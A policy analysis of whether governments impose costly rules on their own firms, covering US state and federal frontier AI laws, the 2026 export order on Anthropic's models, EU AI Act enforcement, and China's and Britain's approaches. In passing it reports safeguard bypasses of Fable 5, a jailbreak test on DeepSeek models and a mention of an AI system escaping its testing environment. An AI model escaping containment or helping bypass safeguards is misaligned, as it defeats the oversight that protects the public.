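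The directive's reach over foreign companies answered European companies' complaint about unfair competition, but it also gave foreign governments a reason to oppose the law. The Commission estimated that its whole package of cuts, which also covered environmental reporting, would save companies about €6 billion a year. By contrast, the directive's defenders could offer European voters little except the knowledge that the goods they bought had done less harm.

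### Scoring the cases

The table scores each rule on the five conditions for a costly rule, with the bribery ban as a seventh case. "Partly" means the rule met a condition only for some companies or only some of the time.

| Rule | Harm at home | Reaches foreign rivals | Rivals' governments adopt it | Scandal or organised demand | Companies cannot easily leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
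| Encryption exports | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Mostly dropped by 2000 |
| Nuclear exports | Yes | Partly | Yes, by 1992 | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1988 | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Hazardous exports | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Revoked after 33 days |
| Minimum tax | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | US tax lasted; OECD rules now exempt US groups from the main cross-border charges |
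| Supply-chain duties | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | French law lasted; EU directive cut back |
| Foreign bribery | Partly | Yes, from 1998 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Law lasted; enforcement rose, then paused in 2025 |

Whether a rule also bound foreign competitors best distinguishes the rules that lasted from those that governments dropped. The two rules that governments dropped almost entirely could not reach foreign competitors, whose own governments either never adopted similar rules or soon abandoned them. The nuclear and banking rules, which have lasted longest in a form that burdens companies, are also the two that competitors' governments adopted most fully.

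The next factor is harm at home. It explains why Congress kept the nuclear law during the fourteen years when France would not join, and its absence explains why Reagan could revoke the hazardous exports order so easily. But the risk of harm at home is not enough to preserve a control. The security agencies' fears about encryption were real, and the limits on it fell anyway. The French vigilance law shows that a rule can survive without that risk, at least if the rule costs little.

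Scandals help explain why governments adopt rules, but they are a poor guide to how long the rules stay strict. The Rana Plaza collapse was as shocking as Lockheed's bribes, yet twelve years later it did not stop the EU from weakening its directive. In nuclear exports, Iraq provided a new shock just as the first was fading, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group acted on it.

Seven cases chosen for their different outcomes are not enough to establish what caused those outcomes. Even if each condition is scored only as present or absent, five conditions allow 32 combinations, and the table has seven rows. The conditions also tend to occur together. Banking meets all five, so we can't tell from that case which ones were necessary for its outcome. Several scores are debatable, and anyone scoring the cases already knows the outcomes, which may bias the scores.

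Causation may also run the other way, because a rule that survives gives other governments time to copy it. Carter's order did not last long enough for that. If Reagan had kept it for the seventeen years until the Rotterdam Convention, the treaty might now appear to be the reason the order survived.

A rule's legal form is a rival explanation that the five conditions leave out. Carter's hazardous exports policy was an executive order, the encryption limits were mostly regulations, and bribery enforcement depends on prosecutors who answer to the president. Presidents could reverse all three without a vote in Congress, and new presidents reversed two of them within a month of taking office. The nuclear, banking and tax rules rest on statutes, which are much harder to repeal. But the EU directive was also legislation, and the legislature that passed it in 2024 cut it back within two years.

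## How the United States has treated its own frontier labs, 2025–2026

The United States has also made AI policy through both statutes and orders, with states passing the safety laws and the federal government issuing the orders. By late November 2026, Congress had drafted safety requirements but passed none.

### What California and New York require

California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale only the largest models reach. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must follow the safety frameworks they publish and explain in them how they protect their models from theft.

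A developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It must tell the state's emergency office about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not punish employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and applies from January 2027. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Illinois has since added a third frontier law, S.B. 315.

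Neither the California nor the New York law lets officials refuse permission to release a model. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and it breaks the law mainly by ignoring them or by misreporting what it did. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, S.B. 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found that in other states, too, the most demanding bills failed and the modest ones that became law mirrored existing industry practice. Complying therefore costs little for a lab that had already published a framework, so these laws are a weak test of whether an American government will impose a costly rule on its labs.

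### Whether the duties reach harm abroad

S.B. 53's definition of a catastrophe includes deaths and damage anywhere in the world. If a model attacked Brazil's power grid without human direction and did $2 billion of damage, that would count. Legislators had little reason to limit the definition geographically, since a pathogen released in Mexico could soon reach San Diego. As a result, tests that Californians wanted for their own benefit also benefit foreigners.

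The law protects people abroad much less once something has gone wrong. The developer reports to California officials, and the law does not require anyone to warn a foreign government such as Brazil's. Foreign victims cannot use the law to claim compensation. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, so a developer need not plan for what the American armed forces might lawfully do with its model in another country.

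### The campaign against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before California passed S.B. 53. A 2025 Senate proposal offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure on the condition that they stop enforcing restrictions on AI models for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a fact sheet defending the plan, contrasted American enterprise with "the command-and-control policies of Europe". It warned that unless Congress acted, the country was at "serious risk of ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China".

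This was pure shielding, because the plan would have suspended the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so fear of China was evidently not enough to pass it.

Trump then tried something similar without Congress, through his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order could not repeal a state law. Government lawyers would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and no federal statute covered frontier AI safety. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later in December anyway. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), an American law firm.

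### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal safety duties and, for three years, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace all three. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

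The sponsors took comments for seven weeks, narrowed the pre-emption and turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. They introduced that bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers of duties, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
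|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

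The bill's top tier goes well beyond California's S.B. 53, which lets a developer set its own standard. A verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

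Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't specify whose benefits and risks the verifier should count. Suppose hypothetically that a model brings benefits worth 10, all of them to Americans, and an expected harm of 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere. The model passes if the verifier counts only American harm and fails if the verifier counts everyone's. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would write the rules for these assessments, so an administration could probably settle the question either way without a vote in Congress.

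On paper, the bill also covers foreign rivals, because it applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company that sells a frontier model to Americans. Alibaba's revenue is far above the highest threshold. But the spending test counts only money "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", and a court might have to decide whether that includes salaries Alibaba pays in Hangzhou. Even if it does, an American court could do little about Alibaba's sales in Brazil, where an audited American lab would still compete with an unaudited Chinese one.

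The bill's coverage could also shrink. The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but cannot lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on the use of AI and on protecting children. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal duties. This would give those duties some protection that the bribery ban never had, because a president could tell federal prosecutors to stop enforcing them but could not tell California's attorney general to do the same.

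However, if the Justice Department sues over the same violations, the state's case must wait, and it resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding the merits. The department could therefore shield a lab by suing it and settling cheaply. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* had pointed to the same federal power in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also says that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

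LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. That left about six weeks before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

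### The case for one national standard

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend pre-emption as protecting both the public and American industry. Obernolte says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the act would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". Trahan promises safety "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentions an advanced AI system that escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and argues that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites".

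The 2025 Senate fact sheet and these sponsors appeal to competitiveness but draw different conclusions. The fact sheet suggests that any rule on American labs helps Chinese ones. If so, a federal rule does as much damage as a state rule, and a stricter federal rule does more. The complaint about a patchwork of laws is about duplication, such as having to report one incident to several offices under different deadlines. A single federal law can remove that duplication even if it is stricter than the laws it replaces.

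Duplicate state rules do not yet seem to burden labs much. A lab that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's 15-day one too. The argument about duplication would be stronger if states made demands that a lab could not meet with the same tests and documents.

Opponents of pre-emption mostly attacked the June draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the protection states now provide into a "federal ceiling". He argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption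 made it harmful on balance.

The narrower July bill addresses part of this criticism, but whether it leaves people better protected depends largely on enforcement. If Washington enforced it, people in Brazil would benefit from verifiers and emergency powers that California cannot offer. If it became law but went largely unenforced, they could lose the benefit of the state rules and get little in return.

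### Voluntary review of new models

While Congress debated safety duties, the administration grew worried about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model.

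The White House prepared an order under which the government would examine such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed a version without ceremony on 2 June. That version gave the government up to 30 days to examine a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

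According to Ropes & Gray, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and decide what score would make it a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer such a model for examination before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they would choose together with the government. The order states that its provisions on model releases do not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House added that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight government overreach.

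The order was meant to benefit Americans. It directed the government to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, including with the new models. Foreigners might also benefit when a developer fixed software they used. But the NSA spies on foreign governments as well as defending American ones, and early access to these models could help it do both. Ropes & Gray expects that non-American developers, or their governments, may object to giving models to a foreign intelligence agency.

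Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled in its first year. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked the order's voluntary approach but warned that officials could "weaponize" their power to choose models and partners against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

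### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. It passes some kinds of questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model instead of answering them. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only through Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by then.

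On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to ensure it complied immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

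Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find exploitable flaws in software, a concern linked to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and did not give ordinary users Mythos's more sensitive abilities. It said the government had sent no detailed written support for its position. It also argued that no developer could yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that holding the industry to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

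The ban was a crude way to keep a hacking tool from criminals, because its terms still allowed American criminals to use Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, which also affected American defenders. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that even the NSA had been using Mythos and was affected. It also notes that downloadable Chinese models were beginning to show similar hacking abilities. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems.

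Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable stayed under the ban until 30 June, when the government withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

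### What Anthropic agreed to do

Anthropic trained a new safety filter that, by its account, blocks the reported workaround more than 99 per cent of the time. It promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, and on how developers should respond. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, quotes the company's hope that this would lead to "systematic rules for the whole industry" and perhaps serve as a model for international coordination.

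The new filter shows that an export control can lead indirectly to a safer product. Switching the models off was enough to comply with the order, but Anthropic wanted its customers back, so it improved the safeguards while the order was in force. When it restored Fable worldwide, users abroad got the improved version too.

Foreign governments had no part in deciding what counted as safe enough. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That test would not have obliged him to act if Fable had caused harm only in Brazil. The episode shows that the United States will disrupt one of its leading labs when officials see a danger to Americans, but it is poor evidence that they would do the same to protect people in other countries.

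### Security or retaliation

The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic called this retaliation. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the designation, and the government appealed. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The June order may therefore have been partly a punishment, which would make it weaker evidence that the government puts security ahead of business.

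OpenAI's experience suggests that retaliation does not fully explain the order against Anthropic. OpenAI had no such quarrel with the administration, yet on 26 June it limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, initially giving access only to partners the government had approved. The government may have used a legal order against Anthropic and only a request to OpenAI because of timing rather than favouritism, since Anthropic's models were already in use, while OpenAI had not yet released its own and could agree to wait. The public facts are consistent with a real security concern, but they do not rule out that the quarrel also had an influence.

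The United States probably stood to lose less in sales than Anthropic did. Some customers who lost Fable could use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI or Google, so much of the business may have stayed in the country. An order against a single lab therefore costs a home state less in lost sales than a lasting rule that binds all of its labs, and is easier to impose without waiting for China.

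### Who gets access first

Bove reports that federal agencies and more than 100 companies based in the United States were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, in the partial release on 26 June. Foreign organisations that wanted to use it to check their own systems had to wait. The delay was only a few days, but the government could use the same method to make them wait much longer for a model it considered more dangerous.

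Officials had by then influenced access to the newest models of two leading labs, although the 2 June order described its review as voluntary. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the best route to a wider release, but said government reviews of who gets access should not become the long-term default. Under such reviews, a host state's hospitals and banks may depend for access on a decision in Washington that they have no right to contest.

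The FRONTIER Act would give developers some protection against another sudden order. The commerce secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and let it expire unless there was a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk. But the June order rested on export-control powers and national security, and a future secretary might use those grounds again to avoid the new procedure. The bill's summary describes a right to a hearing for the developer but does not mention foreign customers or their governments.

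## Protection from foreign regulators, and the record of China and Europe

A home state can shield its companies from other countries' rules as well as its own. President Trump made this general policy in a February memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025). It commits the government to impose tariffs or take other action when a foreign tax, fine or regulation unfairly burdens American companies. Its targets include digital taxes, limits on sending data abroad and rules on content moderation. It does not mention AI safety, but it directs officials to consider any foreign regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies", which would include a European order to withdraw an American model.

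### Retaliation over tax, competition and speech

Washington's main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president put tariffs on a country whose practices are unreasonable or discriminatory. The tariffs can fall on industries outside the dispute. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Feng 2026), notes that European exporters with no connection to technology could face tariffs because of the EU's treatment of American platforms. Those exporters would then have a reason to lobby their own governments against the rules.

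The oldest dispute is over digital services taxes, which take a share of what a company earns from a country's users. France has charged 3 per cent since 2019 and Britain 2 per cent since 2020. The first Trump administration investigated these taxes but suspended its retaliation while governments negotiated over international tax rules. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. A year later, according to *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (Binkley, 2026), Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. France and Britain still had their taxes at the time.

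The fight over competition law is about the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) notes that the fact sheet issued with the 2025 memorandum named this law and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful and illegal content. In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office had possible actions against several countries' digital barriers "in draft" (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 21 July American lawmakers asked Trump to investigate both European laws.

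Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Google €890 million. It found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2 per cent of the EU's budget. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

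In November the United States proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). USTR (2026) based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China, and not on the digital rules that Trump had promised to punish.

The US government has used visas as well as tariffs, such as the one on Brazil, in disputes over speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who censor Americans. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, including Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later counted Grok's sexualised images. Breton had been responsible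 for both the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, but the department's complaint was about speech.

Greer's office also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies that month. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the office named Mistral alongside much larger companies such as SAP and DHL. This made France's only frontier lab a possible target in a dispute about other companies' taxes and platforms.

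### American objections to AI rules

The American government has objected to European AI rules too, though mostly in speeches and letters. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose a draft code of practice for AI developers. The code covered safety testing, so the letter was direct pressure against a frontier safety rule.

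The tariff threats have concerned tax, competition and speech. This is only weak evidence that Washington would tolerate foreign AI safety rules, because until August 2026 the Commission could not fine a lab under the AI Act or order it to change a model, so there was little to retaliate against. In the Google case, Trump announced the investigation only after the Commission had imposed a fine, although the law had existed for years. Washington's response to a large AI Act fine on OpenAI would be much better evidence.

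American trade agreements may also restrict AI rules indirectly. South Korea has promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank that favours more trade pressure on foreign digital rules. South Korea's AI law sets extra duties for the largest models. The duties apply equally to all nationalities, but the companies that build such models are mostly American, so a lab could argue that the duties discriminate in effect. European platform rules have drawn the same complaint.

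### How the EU's AI Act reaches American labs

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. The basic duties are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

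The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must test such a model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so a danger that threatened only Brazilians would not count.

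Most leading labs chose to comply through the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 despite the American letter. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Meta must still comply with the Act itself. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

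The American signatories therefore accepted a code that their own government had lobbied against. Like the American state laws, though, the code consists mostly of practices that several signatories already followed, and CSIS notes that the Act does not mandate outside evaluations. So their willingness to sign is weak evidence of how they would react to a European rule that forced them to delay or redesign a model.

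The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model and order the developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Google's parent company, which had revenue of $403 billion last year, the maximum would be about $12 billion.

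Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information. A company can be fined just for failing to answer or giving misleading answers. The European Commission says its AI Office will continue to rely first on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and may use formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

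As of early December 2026, no AI Act fine against an American lab was publicly known. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, and outsiders can't see what a lab concedes in private talks.

European regulators have used laws other than the AI Act against AI products. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok's images under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. A single host state can therefore change what a foreign lab does, at least when the change is easy to make and the market is large.

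### What the EU delayed, and who wanted the delay

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The rules now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, the same day Trump announced his trade investigation, but the shared date doesn't show that the delay was a concession to him. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU governments and the European Parliament had agreed on the main terms in May 2026.

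The official reason for changing the deadline was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The standards were indeed not ready, but political pressure helps explain why the EU did not keep the deadline and tell companies to manage without them.

Much of that pressure came from European companies. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The day before the Commission made its proposal, the French and German governments called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. American technology companies also lobbied for changes, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering concessions under pressure from them and the US government.

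The contents of the amending law fit the European explanation better. It delays the high-risk rules, which would have applied to banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe. It also amends the EU's regulations on machinery and civil aviation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and spares machine makers from overlapping safety rules. This matters a great deal to German engineering companies but hardly at all to OpenAI. Some American companies sell high-risk systems in Europe and also gain from the delay, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which the chief executives had also asked to pause. The law even expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

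It also added a ban to the AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Grok scandal had made such systems a political issue. The ban applies to everyone, including American companies.

The Digital Markets Act is another test of the American explanation. Trump had threatened Europe over that law much more openly than over the AI Act, yet the Commission fined Google under it two weeks after the AI amendments passed. If the Commission gave in easily to Washington, it would probably have held back there first. It may still have softened the penalty. The fine was about 0.25 per cent of Alphabet's annual revenue, while the law allows up to 10 per cent. American pressure could likewise lead the AI Office to enforce the AI Act more gently, even if the text stays the same.

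### France and Germany in 2023

Before the AI Act passed, France and Germany had tried to weaken its rules on general-purpose models, then called "foundation models". The European Parliament wanted binding duties for these models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, which can be dangerous or harmless, and not the underlying technology.

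France and Germany each had a promising company to protect. Mistral was seven months old and already France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who held shares in the company. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just announced more than $500 million in funding from investors that included Bosch and SAP. Officials may have sincerely believed that regulating uses of AI was the better approach, but that approach also suited both companies.

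Binding duties passed anyway in December 2023, and President Macron complained that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". The strictest duties applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, well above any model Mistral had released by then, and developers of smaller open models were exempt from some of the paperwork. France and Germany failed to stop the rule, but the version that passed burdened their companies' American rivals more heavily.

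The EU's voting system helps explain why France, Germany and Italy could not stop the law. A group of governments can normally block a law only if it includes at least four countries and represents more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three have about 47 per cent of the population, but they needed a fourth country. Most of the other members had no lab of their own to protect and were, in effect, host states. All 27 governments eventually approved the text. If AI law had been left to national governments, France might well have chosen the voluntary codes.

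Aleph Alpha later stopped competing to build the largest models, but Germany still asked for a delay in 2025. The wish to protect a national lab therefore explains only part of Germany's position. German manufacturers that use AI, which are far more numerous than German labs, also had reason to want lighter rules. Shielding explains France's position better, because Mistral was still competing and its chief executive was publicly asking for a pause.

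### China's exemption for services abroad

China regulates AI heavily at home. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to respect "core socialist values", use lawful training data and protect personal information. A chatbot that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

Article 2 limits these duties to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore cover Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot for Chinese users, but not Cici, a separate chatbot it has offered abroad. They also apply to foreign services offered in China, and article 20 lets the authorities block those that break the rules.

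Later rules have the same territorial limit. The labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, cover providers already subject to China's domestic internet rules. Draft rules published that December for chatbots that imitate human companions also covered only services for the public in China, so neither set of rules would have helped a Brazilian whose photograph a Chinese app had altered.

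This may result more from who writes the rules than from a deliberate policy of shielding. The lead agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, exists mainly to control what circulates on the Chinese internet, so a chatbot used only in São Paulo is outside its job. The effect on the chatbot's users is the same either way. China's draft law on bribery abroad suggests that Beijing has no general objection to regulating its companies' foreign conduct and could close the gap in AI if it wanted to.

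Some effects of the domestic rules still reach foreign users, because many Chinese models are open-weight. These models often avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. Protection against misuse seems to carry over less. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and the models tested are now old. But the comparison illustrates that strict rules on content need not make a model safe in other ways.

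Host states have had to regulate Chinese labs themselves. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Like the Brazilian agencies dealing with X, the authority had little power over the people who built the model.

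Beijing pays closer attention to technology and companies leaving China. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with its export controls. Like American export controls, these measures protect the home state rather than foreign users, and they have not stopped Chinese labs from publishing their models for anyone to download.

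### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain is a partial home state. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law can reach the work it does there, but its American owner could move that work. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly from fear of driving AI companies away. This is a clearer case of American influence than the EU's delay, though the report relies on unnamed sources, and Britain's own hopes for investment also gave it a reason to delay.

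Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in his office's statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a forum of large economies. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants these international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for one.

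The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States, China, France and Germany, so an agreement there could cover every country with a lab near the frontier. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, and the United States has resisted much weaker commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

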